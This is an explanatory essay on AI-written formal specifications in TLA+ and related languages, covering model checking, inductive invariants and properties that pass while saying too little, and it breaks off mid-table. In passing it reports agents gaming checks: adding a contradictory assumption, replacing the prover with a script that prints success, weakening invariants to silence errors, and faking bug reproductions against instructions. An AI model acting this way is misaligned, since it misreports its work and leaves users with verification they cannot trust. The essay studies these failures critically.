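# Accepting AI-Written Formal Specifications Without Understanding Their Invariants

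## What a formal specification states and what a checker confirms

A formal specification describes mathematically what a system may do and which properties it must satisfy. Engineers write specifications mainly for systems in which many things happen at once, such as a database that keeps copies of its records on several machines. They usually write them in TLA+, a language the computer scientist Leslie Lamport designed in the 1990s. A program called a model checker then explores the states the system can reach and searches for violations of the properties. If it finds none, it reports that it found no error.

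Until recently, the person reading that message had usually written the specification too, but language models have made this less common. In *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, Wayne (2026) reported in March that 4% of the TLA+ specifications on GitHub contained the word "Claude", Anthropic's language model. Wayne, who teaches TLA+, took this as a sign that people had long been interested in formal methods but had lacked the skill. Someone without that skill can now have a specification that passes its check and be unable to name any of the properties that were checked.

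### States, steps and properties

A TLA+ specification describes a system using a fixed set of variables. A state assigns a value to each variable, a step leads from one state to the next, and a behaviour is an infinite sequence of states. If the system stops, the behaviour repeats the last state forever.

Two formulas determine which behaviours the model allows. Init is true of the permitted starting states. Next is true of the permitted steps, and relates old values to new ones: a prime marks the new value, so `x' = x + 1` is a step that raises x by one. Merz (2025), in *Specifying and Verifying Algorithms in TLA+*, gives the standard form that combines them:

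```
Spec == Init /\ [][Next]_vars
```

The formula means that the behaviour starts in a state that satisfies Init and always moves by Next. `[]` means "always", and `/\` means "and". The brackets with the subscript `vars` also permit stuttering steps, which leave every variable unchanged. Where Next permits several steps from the same state, the model contains all the resulting behaviours and assigns them no probabilities. A property of the system must hold in all of them.

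The simplest property is an invariant, which is true in every state the system can reach. In *What TLA+ can and can't check*, Wayne (2026) gives the example that at most one traffic light is green. Invariants are safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. Liveness properties require that something good eventually happens, for instance that every message on a queue reaches a reader. Lamport (1977) introduced the terms safety and liveness in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*.

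A violation of a safety property shows up after finitely many steps, and nothing that happens later can undo it. No finite run can violate a liveness property, because the required event might still happen. Liveness therefore needs a fairness assumption, which excludes behaviours in which a step stays possible forever but never occurs. Without it, a system could violate any progress requirement by stuttering, which means repeating the same state forever.

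TLC, the standard model checker for TLA+, computes the starting states from Init and puts them in a queue. It takes states from the queue one at a time, works out every successor that Next permits, and queues those it has not seen before, checking the invariants as it goes. When the queue is empty, TLC has covered every reachable state. TLC searches level by level, so when it finds a broken invariant, it can print a shortest run that leads to the violation. To check liveness, it also records the steps between states and examines the whole graph.

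All this works only if the number of states is finite, and in practice fairly small. The specification's author therefore has to choose sizes, such as three servers or a queue with room for one item, and an error may appear only at some sizes. Merz's course begins with a queue that producers fill and consumers empty. With one producer, one consumer and room for one item, the queue works. With a second consumer, TLC finds a deadlock, a state from which no step is possible. But larger sizes quickly require much more computation. *The internet discovers TLA+. Now what?* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2026) gives a tutorial example in which an election among three computers has 38 states and the same election among nine has more than a million.

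### A shop with one item

Suppose a shop has one item left and two callers who want it. Each caller first reads the stock. To confirm the purchase, the caller writes back the value it read minus one, and the shop adds one to its count of items sold. In TLA+:

```
---------------------- MODULE Shop ----------------------
EXTENDS Integers
CONSTANT Callers
VARIABLES stock, sold, phase, seen
vars == <<stock, sold, phase, seen>>

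Init == /\ stock = 1
        /\ sold  = 0
        /\ phase = [c \in Callers |-> "new"]
        /\ seen  = [c \in Callers |-> 0]

Read(c) == /\ phase[c] = "new"
           /\ stock > 0
           /\ seen'  = [seen EXCEPT ![c] = stock]
           /\ phase' = [phase EXCEPT ![c] = "read"]
           /\ UNCHANGED <<stock, sold>>

Confirm(c) == /\ phase[c] = "read"
              /\ stock' = seen[c] - 1
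              /\ sold'  = sold + 1
              /\ phase' = [phase EXCEPT ![c] = "done"]
              /\ UNCHANGED seen

Next == \E c \in Callers : Read(c) \/ Confirm(c)
Spec == Init /\ [][Next]_vars

NeverNegative == stock >= 0
Conserved     == stock + sold = 1
=========================================================
```

The variable `phase` records how far each caller has got, and `seen` holds the value each caller read. `EXCEPT` changes one caller's entry and leaves the others unchanged. `Next` means that some caller either reads or confirms. The lines without primes are conditions for the step, so a caller can read only if it is new and something is in stock.

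Now suppose the author asks TLC to check one invariant, `NeverNegative`, for two callers. By default TLC also reports deadlocks, but the shop should come to rest once the item has gone, so the author turns that check off. TLC visits nine states and finds no error. One of the behaviours it has covered is this:

| Step | Stock | Sold | Value held by A | Value held by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | none | none |
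| A reads | 1 | 0 | 1 | none |
| B reads | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A confirms | 0 | 1 | | 1 |
| B confirms | 0 | 2 | | |

The shop has sold its only item twice. Stock never dropped below zero, because both callers wrote back the same number, 0. If the author adds `Conserved` to the list, TLC reports a violation and prints this run, or the same run with the callers swapped. No shorter run violates `Conserved`. With only one caller, the flawed design passes even `Conserved`, because there is no other caller to read the stock between the read and the write.

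The usual repair is to let a confirmation succeed only if the stock still equals the value the caller read. That takes one more condition in `Confirm`:

```
/\ stock = seen[c]
```

After A confirms, the stock is 0 and B still holds 1, so B can no longer confirm. This removes the state with two sales, and both invariants hold in the eight states that remain.

B, however, is now stuck. It has read the stock, it cannot confirm, and the model contains no other step for it. Neither invariant is any help here, because a caller who waits forever does nothing forbidden. TLC's deadlock check would have stopped at this state, but it would also have stopped at the ordinary end of a sale, which is why the author turned it off. What the author needs is a liveness property:

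```
Answered == \A c \in Callers :
              (phase[c] = "read") ~> (phase[c] = "done")
```

The arrow `~>` means "leads to", so the formula requires that a caller who has read is done at some later point. The fairness assumption `WF_vars(Next)` means that the shop cannot stop while a step remains possible. Under this assumption, the flawed design satisfies `Answered` and the repaired design violates it, so the repair gained safety but lost liveness. Adding a step that moves a caller to the phase "refused" when the stock no longer matches restores liveness, provided a refusal counts as an answer in `Answered`.

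An exercise in the tutorial by Mészáros and colleagues shows the extreme case of the same trade-off. A typing error stops the leader election from doing anything, but the check that there are never two leaders still passes.

### Why the repaired shop works

TLC can establish that the repaired shop with two callers never sells more than one item. Its output is a count of states, though, and gives no reason. The reason takes the form of an inductive invariant. Lamport (2018), in *Using TLC to Check Inductive Invariance*, sets out what it takes to prove that a formula I is true in every reachable state. One looks for a formula Inv that meets three conditions:

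1. `Init => Inv`: Inv is true at the start.
2. `Inv /\ Next => Inv'`: if Inv is true before a step, it is true afterwards.
3. `Inv => I`: wherever Inv is true, so is I.

The first two make Inv inductive, so it holds in every state the system can reach. Lamport remarks that using I itself as Inv seldom works for the invariants people care about, and it doesn't work for the shop. Let I be `sold <= 1`, which is true in all eight reachable states of the repaired design. It is also true in an unreachable state with stock 1, sold 1 and a caller who has read 1. In that state the stock equals the value read, so the caller may confirm, which raises sold to 2 and makes I false.

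The shop can never get into that state, since it would have to sell its item and still have it. But nothing in `sold <= 1` excludes it. The induction fails because the formula leaves out the fact that matters, which is the link between what the shop has sold and what it has left. A stronger formula supplies it:

```
Inv == /\ stock + sold = 1
       /\ stock >= 0
       /\ \A c \in Callers : phase[c] = "read" => seen[c] > 0
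```

At the start the stock is 1, sold is 0 and nobody has read, so Inv is true. A read changes neither stock nor sold, and it can happen only when the stock is positive, so the caller then holds a positive value. A confirmation can happen only if the stock equals the value the caller holds. The new stock is then one less than the old and sold is one more, so the sum is still 1, and the new stock is at least 0 because the value was positive. A refusal, if the design includes one, changes none of these numbers. Since stock and sold add up to 1 and stock is not negative, sold cannot exceed 1.

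Every part of Inv is necessary. Without the last line, a caller could hold 0 while the stock is 0, and a confirmation would reduce the stock to minus one. Without the middle line, every step would still preserve the formula, but it would allow a stock of minus five and six sales. Inv also has an unwritten requirement that the numbers be integers. Otherwise, half an item in stock, half an item sold and a caller who has read one half would satisfy all three lines, and the next confirmation would leave a stock of minus one half. Lamport notes that an inductive invariant almost always has to state which values each variable can take.

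The argument also shows where the original design fails. Without the condition `stock = seen[c]`, nothing ties the new stock to the old one, so "sum is still 1" no longer follows from "sum is 1".

TLC can test whether a formula is inductive if Init is replaced by the formula, so that the search starts from every state where the formula is true, reachable or not. For `sold <= 1`, it would find the bad confirmation in one step. Larger specifications can have too many starting states to check. Lamport's example is the bakery algorithm, a method for letting processes take turns. With three processes and numbers from 0 to 4, about 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> states have values of the right type, although an ordinary invariant check on the same model takes only about ten minutes on a laptop. He therefore had TLC start from random samples of such states. Any error found this way is real, but finding none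 doesn't prove that the formula is inductive. When he tried this on three of his own old specifications, he found that none of the formulas he had believed to be inductive were.

### Proof for every size

The argument about the shop does not depend on the number of callers, so it holds for two callers and for two million, a number no search through states could cover. TLAPS, the TLA+ Proof System, checks arguments of this kind. The author writes the proof as a hierarchy of small steps. TLAPS turns each step into one or more proof obligations and passes them to other programs, including the solver Z3 and the proof assistant Isabelle. A proof that passes covers every size the specification allows, whereas TLC checks only the sizes in its configuration.

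But somebody has to find the inductive invariant. *TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the election protocol in etcd, a widely used data store. Servers hold elections in numbered terms, and the property to prove is that no two servers lead in the same term. Like `sold <= 1`, this property is too weak to prove by induction on its own. The proof uses a stronger invariant, which is that a server leads only if a quorum voted for it, and that no server votes for two candidates in the same term. A quorum is a group large enough to share a member with any other quorum. Two leaders in the same term would therefore have a voter in common, and since that voter supported only one candidate, the two leaders must be the same server.

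An AI agent wrote that proof, including its invariant. For years such proofs were rare. Demirbas (2026), a co-author of the paper, wrote in a blog post about it that in practice "almost everyone model checks and almost nobody proves", and admitted to having avoided TLAPS because it was too hard. Agents have changed this within a year. Cheng and colleagues collected 265 properties from 95 specifications and tested agents on 70 hard properties. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, proved 31. Demirbas adds that the test set leaves out classic algorithms such as Paxos because current agents already prove them.

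The experiment also showed that a success message can appear without a valid proof. One agent added an assumption equivalent to "false" to a specification of ZooKeeper, a coordination service, which made any statement provable. Another replaced the TLAPS program with a short script that printed that all 214 obligations had been proved. Cheng and colleagues had built their test system to catch this. It keeps the specification and the target properties read-only, traces every lemma a proof relies on, and repeats the final check in a clean environment with the original tools. Someone who asks an agent for a proof on their own laptop may have none of these safeguards.

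### What a passed check leaves open

If the tools are genuine and the check passes, the author knows that the model satisfies the listed properties, for the chosen sizes if TLC did the checking and for all sizes if TLAPS did. Authors often believe the check showed more than this, and the difference between what they believe it showed and what it did show is the verification gap. The gap has three parts, and any one of them can be large even when the others are absent.

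The properties may not express the intent, that is, what the person responsible wants the system to do. `NeverNegative` was true of a shop that sold one item twice. Even `Answered` covers only callers who have read the stock, so it holds although a caller who arrives after the sale never gets a reply. Somebody has to decide whether the shop should reply to that caller. Some intentions also cannot be stated directly in TLA+, because a property there has to hold of each behaviour taken by itself. Wayne points out that one therefore cannot directly state that some outcome is possible, or that 95% of responses arrive within five milliseconds.

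The model may not match the code. In the repaired model, a single step compares the stock with the value read and writes the new stock. In a real shop, the comparison and the write may be two database commands. Both callers can then pass the comparison before either writes, so the double sale can happen again even though TLC's result for the model is still correct. Agreement between the model's steps and the code's is called conformance. SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real-world systems in TLA+?* describes a common way to test it, which is to compare recorded runs of the code with the model.

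People easily overestimate how well they understand why a program's properties hold, as Lamport (2009) shows with a very small program in *Teaching Concurrency*. Each process in a ring sets its own x to 1, then copies its left neighbour's x into its own y, and stops. When all have stopped, at least one y is 1. The algorithm works because it maintains an inductive invariant, and in Lamport's view anyone who cannot name it does not completely understand the algorithm. One such invariant is that every process past its first instruction has x equal to 1 and, if all have stopped, some y is 1. The obvious explanation is instead that the last process to write its y must find a 1 to copy, but Lamport objects that a process does not write 1 because it was last. What it does depends only on the current state, not on the order in which the others wrote.

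This kind of knowledge matters as soon as somebody changes the shop's design. Suppose the owner wants refunds, and a programmer proposes to put the item back in stock first and correct the sales count a moment later. Anyone who knows that the shop works because stock and sold always add up to 1 can see the problem without running anything. Between the two steps, stock and sold are both 1, so a new caller who reads and confirms then raises the sales count to 2.

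## How language models write specifications and where the person stops checking

Someone who writes the shop's specification by hand must decide which facts become variables, what counts as a single step, how many callers to allow and which formulas TLC should check. A coding agent, a language model that can read files and run programs, can make all these decisions itself. The person types a request such as "model the checkout in TLA+ and look for race conditions" and later reads that the check passed. A race condition is an error, like the double sale, that depends on the order in which simultaneous activities take their steps.

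### From a prompt to a passed check

*The Coming AI Revolution in Distributed Systems* (Huang, 2025) gives an early and detailed account of the procedure, as used at Azure Storage, Microsoft's cloud storage service. Huang's team gave the coding assistant GitHub Copilot the name of a feature and the directory that held its code. At that point the team had decided little beyond which part of the system to examine.

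The agent found the relevant files, described the architecture and drafted a TLA+ model with more than ten invariants. Before anything was verified, the agent had already made most of the choices on which the later results depend. Huang's team read the draft before going on. The main safety invariant was the one they had expected, but the model lacked the system's etags, version labels that let a write succeed only if nobody has changed the object since the writer read it. (The repaired shop does much the same when it compares the stock with the value the caller read.) The team told the agent to look into etags, and it went back to the code and added them to the model.

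The draft then goes through SANY, the TLA+ parser, which checks that the text is well-formed TLA+, regardless of what system it describes. SANY's error messages are known to be hard for beginners to interpret, but an agent can run the parser, fix the faulty line and repeat until no errors remain. Huang's agent needed one repair.

The next step is to run TLC, which needs a separate configuration file that sets the sizes and lists the properties to check. The agent can write this file too. TLC does not check an invariant that is in the specification but not listed in this file. In Huang's case, TLC found a violation of the main invariant, and the agent traced it to a deletion that coincided with the addition of a reference. The team also asked the agent to search the code's change history, where it found a lock that the model had left out. Within hours, the work had exposed a real race that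 code reviews and extensive tests had missed. A server that had just lost its role as leader could delete data while the new leader was adding a reference to it.

When SANY and TLC both stop reporting errors, the agent writes a summary, which for many users is the first thing they read after their own prompt. Huang's team had already intervened twice by then. At least one of those interventions, the request about etags, came from people who knew the system, and a user who has never heard of etags can't notice that they are missing.

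### Three ways to silence an error

Suppose an agent has written the flawed shop from the previous section, with two callers and the invariant `Conserved`, which requires stock and sold to add up to 1. TLC reports the double sale. The agent can now make the error go away in any of these ways:

| What the agent revises | Change | States | TLC's result | Real shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | `Confirm` also requires `stock = seen[c]` | 8 | No error | Sells once, if the code gets the same change |
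| Model | `Read` also requires that no other caller is between reading and confirming | 5 | No error | Still sells twice |
| Property | `stock + sold >= 1` replaces `stock + sold = 1` | 9 | No error | Still sells twice |

The second change describes a shop that serves one caller at a time, unlike the real one. The third leaves the double sale in the model but no longer forbids it, because the new formula allows totals above 1, such as 0 in stock and 2 sold. The formula looks sensible because it still guarantees that no item gets lost. In all three cases the agent can truthfully write "the violation is resolved and all invariants pass". The number of states differs, but this helps only a reader who has worked out how many there should be.

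In June 2025, Wayne experimented with Claude 3.7 for *AI is a gamechanger for TLA+ users* (2025), an article in the newsletter Computer Things. When TLC found a race, Claude sometimes proposed a good repair, but it often suggested evading the problem, either by declaring the race acceptable or by adding a constraint that races do not happen. Wayne objects that a specification has to describe the mechanism that prevents the race.

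The problem persists with later models. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents write TLA+ specifications of existing code and use them to search for bugs. Weakened invariants and manipulated models are among the habits the system has to guard against. The same weakness can affect training. *TLA-Prover* (2026) describes a language model trained with TLC's results as a reward, and includes an additional test to stop invariants that are always true from earning credit.

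Forbidding the agent to change the properties would not solve this, because sometimes a property is wrong. Raft, a widely used protocol for keeping copies of a log on several servers, requires that a committed entry be on durable storage. MongoDB, a database whose replication follows Raft, can report an entry as committed once a majority of servers hold it in memory. Its developers chose this to make writes faster. Specula's agent found this decision in the code's history and correctly used a weaker invariant. In another case, an agent specifying a network switch assumed that two gateways are never both on standby. TLC kept finding legitimate situations in which they were, and the agent needed four revisions to get the invariant right.

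Somebody therefore has to judge whether a change to a property corrects a mistake or hides one. Specula leaves this judgment to the agent but requires it to cite evidence. For 87% of the invariants, the evidence included the code and its comments, and for 20% it included documentation or other literature. Code is better evidence of what a system does than of what its owner wants, especially where the two differ.

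### From experts to everyone

Wayne's first account was favourable despite the bad repairs. Claude fixed syntax errors, explained error traces of more than twenty steps, and added the tedious `UNCHANGED` clauses, which list the variables a step leaves unchanged. It also translated precise descriptions of properties into TLA+. But when Wayne asked it to propose its own properties, almost all were trivial, uninteresting or too close to the implementation. Wayne concluded that language models greatly increase what a person can do with specifications, and worried about losing work as a TLA+ consultant.

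Beginners soon had similar help. In *The AI Revolution in TLA+ Modeling*, a set of slides from November 2025, Huang reports that a colleague wrote her first TLA+ specification for a production system in five hours, having prepared only by watching Lamport's training videos. Huang's own first specification had taken him a month.

Wayne's GitHub count shows that such help had become common by March 2026, though the figure of 4% is rough. It misses specifications by other language models and any file whose author did not mention the tool, and it does not measure how many of the specifications passed a check. Wayne regularly saw some that probably would not even run, for instance because they used `NULL` without defining it. By then, his view of what beginners got out of these tools had become much less favourable. *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* contrasts their work with a later specification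 by Huang that had a far more demanding main property. Huang's expertise may explain the difference, but his system also already had a complete specification in another language. Wayne leaves open whether language models cut the practice a person needs from 80 hours to 20, or only to 75.

The practice became much more widely known in September 2026. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, posted that Claude Opus 5.5 had formalised the Claude Agent SDK, the company's toolkit for building agents, in Lean and sometimes in TLA+. A couple of short prompts had led to 16 pull requests (proposed code changes) fixing bugs and race conditions. According to Mészáros and colleagues, the post had about a million views within days. By late November, programmers were downloading Pi's *agent-formal-verify*, a package for using Cherny's method with several coding agents, about 2,500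 times a month.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports that some readers thought verification now took only a prompt, while others thought nobody knew what the proofs verified. Tolmach and Klaus, who write for the verification company Runtime Verification, accept that the bugs were real and consider the second group half right. Wayne was excited by the attention but called it nonsense that formal methods would solve the problems of AI-written software once and for all.

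### The case for the practice

Most software would have no formal specification if an agent didn't write one. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains why with the example of seL4, an operating system kernel of 8,700 lines whose proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. For most companies, bugs cost less than such a proof would. Kleppmann expects AI to make formal verification mainstream because it lowers this cost and because AI-written code increases the need for checks that don't depend on a human reviewer. Proofs also suit language models particularly well, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the agent can try again.

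Two months later, Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura made a similar prediction in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), arguing that writing specifications will become the core of engineering once proofs are easy to produce. His main example is zlib, a compression library written in C. Claude translated it into Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data always returns the original at every compression level.

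Later results have supported both of them on cost. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Specula needed a median of 3.7 hours and $57 to examine a system, whereas some of the same researchers had earlier spent months writing a single specification by hand.

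Helwer (2026) writes in *The changing role of finite-state model checking* that engineers used to choose between a full proof and a model check that gave perhaps 80% of the confidence for 20% of the effort. Now they can pay for an "incomprehensible auto-generated correctness proof", and Helwer doesn't think it matters much that they can't understand the proof if they trust the proof system.

A program checks every step of the proof, but a person still needs to read the theorem. The zlib theorem applies only to data smaller than one gibibyte, a limit Claude chose because it was enough to complete the proof. De Moura expects such limits to disappear as the tools improve. Until then, only someone who reads the theorem will know about this one. The theorem also doesn't require compression to make the data smaller, so a program that copied its input unchanged in both directions would satisfy it.

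Kleppmann acknowledges that the difficulty will move to the specification, and asks how anyone will know that the proved properties are the ones they cared about. He still counts this as progress, since writing a specification is much easier than writing a proof. Wayne replies that easily written specifications don't improve correctness if they don't verify anything. The two positions are compatible if somebody competent writes or reviews the properties. Kleppmann also imagines agents helping with that step and considers the risk of losing subtleties in translation manageable, but the evidence from beginners' specifications gives less reason for confidence.

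### Finding bugs and certifying correctness

How much a poor specification matters depends on what the person uses it for. If TLC reports the double sale, the shop's owner can try to reproduce it on the real system by starting two purchases, pausing both after they have read the stock, and letting them finish. If the shop sells the item twice, the bug is real, even if the specification is wrong elsewhere.

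Specula relies on this. Its agents turn each violation into a test of the real code and insert pauses to force events into the right order. Of the violations that reached this stage, 47.5% were real bugs. Another 48.8% were false alarms, which the agents used to correct the model or its invariants. The system still found 249 bugs in 48 systems, 207 of them new. The researchers had reported 89 to the developers, who had confirmed 68. One was a deadlock in a library of the GCC compiler that had gone unnoticed for at least five years. The run that found it also found a second bug, and took about six hours of computing and an hour and a half of human review.

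The test is reliable only if the agents run it honestly. When the weaker Sonnet 4.6 replaced Claude Opus 4.8, the agents faked the reproduction of six false bugs by putting the running system into an illegal state. The instructions forbade this, and Opus did not do it.

A check can pass because the agent made an assumption that rules out the race or weakened the property, and TLC then produces no run to compare with the code. The agent investigates the false alarm when a property is too strong, but nothing prompts it to revisit one that is too weak. Cheng, Su and colleagues claim no formal guarantee because their invariants may not cover everything a system should do, and a bug in such a gap can remain undetected. Cherny's 16 pull requests are good evidence of 16 faults, but they don't show how many remain.

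Certifying a system therefore requires decisions that finding bugs does not. For a queue shared by several threads, Tolmach and Klaus ask whether the property should be memory safety or first-in, first-out order, whether memory allocation can fail, and which operations happen in one step. These questions must be answered before a proof can begin, and an agent will supply its own answers if nobody else does.

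Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026), which Wayne co-wrote, shows how much people still contribute when they aim for certification. Claude Fable 5.2 derived TLA+ models from two Raft libraries. The authors chose the features to include and the scenarios to check, and reviewed the safety properties by hand. They then corrected the code and models until the proofs succeeded and every test run of the code agreed with its model. The result holds only for the designs they modelled, with their fixes applied.

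### Errors in the checkers

Model checkers can have bugs too. *Who checks the model checkers?* (Konnov, 2026) describes FuzzTLA, which generates random TLA+ specifications and runs them through both TLC and Apalache, a second model checker that translates specifications into formulas for a solver. If the two disagree, at least one is wrong. After about 20 million specifications, Konnov had recorded 110 problems, including 22 incorrect verdicts: 17 from Apalache, four from TLC and one from Manyan, a new alternative to TLC. In one case, Apalache mistook a set of functions for the empty set, so it left some starting states out of its search and missed errors.

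Four wrong verdicts are few for a search of this size, and one of them involved a formula that Konnov thinks nobody would write by hand. An ordinary user of TLC has much more reason to worry about the properties than about wrong verdicts. But automatic translation can produce formulas like that, and in 2026 programmers began using AI to write new model checkers. Konnov names four recent alternatives to TLC. Manyan already accounts for 21 of the 110 problems, although FuzzTLA tested it in only a few campaigns.

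Lean is designed to limit this risk. In an interview with Lorica (2026), *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, de Moura explains that users have to trust only Lean's kernel, the small part that checks proofs, and can export a proof to other checkers, two of which are themselves verified. TLC produces no proof that another program could check. A user who doubts a "no error" result from TLC can run the same specification through Apalache, but both tools will accept a property that is too weak.

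## Properties that pass because they say too little

Weak properties are easier to satisfy than strong ones. If property A implies property B, every system that satisfies A also satisfies B. Replacing A with B can therefore turn a failed check into a passed one, but never the reverse. The weakest property is `TRUE`, which holds for every system, including incorrect ones.

A weak property is true, but many wrong systems would also satisfy it. For example, the shop that sold one item twice satisfied `NeverNegative`. A vacuous property passes because its condition never arises or because the property is true by definition. The checker prints the same success message for weak, vacuous and strong properties.

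### Assertions that repeat a definition

In *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, Wayne examines a project whose author let a language model write specifications in TLA+ and Alloy. Alloy is a language for describing objects and the relations between them. Its analyser searches for counterexamples with a limited number of objects, in this case up to five of each kind.

The Alloy specification deals with snapshots of data that a computer may import. A snapshot can be signed, and a policy can permit unsigned imports. If P stands for "the policy permits unsigned imports" and Q for "the snapshot is signed", the definition and the two assertions come down to this:

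```
canImport                    P or Q
UnsignedImportMustBeDenied   (not P and not Q) => not canImport
SignedImportMayBeAccepted    Q => canImport
```

If `canImport` is written out as `P or Q`, the assertion about unsigned imports becomes "if neither P nor Q is true, then P-or-Q is false", and the one about signed imports becomes "if Q is true, then P-or-Q is true". Both hold whatever P and Q mean, so no system could violate them. Wayne notes that they check at most whether the author defined `canImport` correctly. The file also lacks a line it needs to compile, so nobody can have run it. With that line added, the analyser would report no counterexample.

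Each snapshot in the file also has a set of signatures, which `canImport` ignores. A more useful assertion would be that, under a policy forbidding unsigned imports, every snapshot that may be imported has at least one signature. The analyser would refute this with a snapshot that is marked "signed" but has no signatures. The author would then have to decide whether the mark alone is enough.

The TLA+ specification has a similar problem. A step called `GadgetPayload` represents the arrival of a payload with a gadget, a piece of code that an attacker can exploit. The step sets `gadgetDetected` to true and `decision` to "block". The property `NoExploitAllowed` then requires that `decision` is "block" whenever `gadgetDetected` is true. Another step could violate this property by changing one variable without changing the other. But a real scanner would probably detect the gadget first and block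 the payload a little later, and some other part of the program could open the payload in between. The model cannot show this failure because detection and blocking happen in a single step.

Wayne calls such properties obvious. They fail when someone leaves out a condition or forgets to update a variable, and they help confirm that the model behaves as expected. He thinks the real value of formal methods comes from subtle properties, which fail because of concurrency, because the model allows several next steps, or because of events several steps apart. He says almost every specification written by AI lacks them. Liveness seems to be especially hard. He and a client explicitly instructed Claude to write a good liveness property or a good property of individual steps, but it kept failing. Wayne does not know whether the cause is the training data or the nature of liveness, and he warns that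 the whole article might be obsolete by June.

His counterexample is `NoStaleStrictRead`, the main property of the specification that Huang, an expert, later produced with a language model. The specification keeps a log of events. The property requires that, for every read in the log, no earlier commit to the same chunk of data has a newer version than the one the reader received. The commit and the read can be many steps apart, with other activity in between, so an author cannot make this property true just by setting two variables in the same step.

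### Conditions that never arise

Suppose a model of a database has the property `down ~> takeover`, meaning that if the main server goes down, a backup eventually takes over. If no step in the model sets `down` to true, TLC reports no error, even if the model contains no backup.

*LASA* (2025), a paper on checking chip security, describes a general way to detect this. One replaces part of the formula with "true" and then with "false", and checks both versions. If the results are the same, that part does not affect the outcome. Here `down ~> FALSE` passes just as `down ~> TRUE` does, so the check does not depend on what `takeover` means. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), Beer and colleagues described the problem in 2001 together with an efficient test, and commercial model checkers now routinely check for it.

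### Assumptions that contradict each other

If the assumptions of a theorem contradict each other, no case satisfies all of them, so any conclusion follows. The agent that added a false assumption to the ZooKeeper specification exploited this openly. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi et al., 2026) gives an example in which a single symbol makes the assumptions contradictory.

One step in a mathematical solution was that if 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, then 3<sup>x+2</sup> = 45, which is correct because 3<sup>x+2</sup> is nine times 3<sup>x</sup>. Researchers changed 45 to 51 and asked Kimina, a language model trained to translate mathematics into Lean, to translate the false claim. Kimina declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, so the assumption is never true and the translation of the false claim has a valid proof. When Kimina translated the correct version,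 it had made x a real number, which allows the assumption to be true.

Cornish and colleagues call this silent correction. To test for it, they took 12,784 steps from solutions that human experts had found free of errors, then used GPT-5.2 to alter each step to make it false. Eight language models translated both versions into Lean, and another model tried to prove or refute every translation. A faithful translation of a false step is also false, so if the translation can be proved, the translator changed the meaning.

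All four models specially trained in Lean translation often corrected errors silently. Four general-purpose models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, did so less often. Of the specially trained models, Goedel was the best on correct steps but the worst on false ones in the three harder of the four problem sets. The test cannot catch every unfaithful translation, because a system that turned each true step into 0 = 0 and each false step into 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

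The same thing happens with people's own mistakes. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 22 of 117 incorrect steps, but for only 18 of 1,038 correct ones. A common cause was that the language model corrected small slips, such as a missing transpose in a matrix product, despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning. Someone who describes a faulty design to a language model has the same problem, because the check can expose the fault only if the translation keeps it.

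### Weak conclusions and strict input conditions

The specification of an ordinary program is usually a contract with two parts: a precondition, which states the inputs the program has to handle, and a postcondition, which states what must be true of its output. Verus checks contracts for Rust programs, and OpenJML checks contracts written in the Java Modeling Language (JML) for Java programs. A contract can pass too easily because its postcondition allows wrong outputs or because its precondition excludes inputs the program should handle.

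*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes a postcondition that is too weak, written by a language model for a function that returns a shortest list from a collection of lists. It requires the result to have the right length but does not require it to come from the collection. For the lists [1, 2] and [3], it would accept [9]. *VERINA* (2025) has a similar case in Lean, where the postcondition checked that the digits of a result were valid but did not forbid leading zeros.

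An example from Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Harness*, has faults on both sides. The Java method `changeCase` turns a lowercase letter into the corresponding capital and a capital into the lowercase letter, and returns any other character unchanged. OpenJML accepted this contract for it:

| Part | What the contract requires | What it should require |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | The character lies between "A" and "z" in the character table | Nothing, since the method handles every character |
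| Postcondition | If the input is a lowercase letter, the output is some capital letter | The corresponding letter in the other case, or the same character if the input is not a letter |

A method that returned "Q" every time would satisfy this contract. The precondition also rules out "+" and "~", although the method handles both correctly, so OpenJML's result does not cover them. Fixing the contract requires a stronger postcondition and a weaker precondition.

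The two faults can also hide each other. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a search for the leftmost position of a number in a sorted array. For the array 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 and the number 20, the answer is position 1, counting from 0. One faulty postcondition accepts any position that holds a 20, such as position 3. One faulty precondition requires every element to be larger than the one before, which excludes arrays with duplicates. With both faults, the precondition removes exactly the inputs for which "leftmost" matters, so tests on the remaining inputs cannot reveal the weak postcondition.

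TLA+ has no separate preconditions, but an author can get the same effect by writing an Init that leaves out a possible starting state or by adding a condition that blocks a possible step.

### A model too small to fail

A wrong design can pass a check of even a strong property if the model is too small. Suppose each server in an election has one vote, and a candidate needs two votes to become leader, however many servers there are. The property is that there is never more than one leader. With three servers, two candidates cannot both get two votes, so TLC finds no error even though it searches every reachable state. With four servers, two candidates can get two votes each and both become leader.

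The specification requires two votes when it should require a majority, but with three servers the two are the same. Trying to prove the property for any number of servers would expose the mistake. An agent that chooses the number of servers itself may well choose three, because the search then finishes quickly.

### How often specifications pass without meaning much

In 2026, four research groups compared an ordinary check of AI-written specifications with a stricter test. Misu and colleagues studied Java, and Wang and colleagues studied Rust. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues) covers Lean, and *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues) covers TLA+.

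| Language | Ordinary check | Stricter test | Share of passes that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | OpenJML proves that the code satisfies the contract | The contract holds on most correct runs and rejects most wrong outputs | 35.6% |
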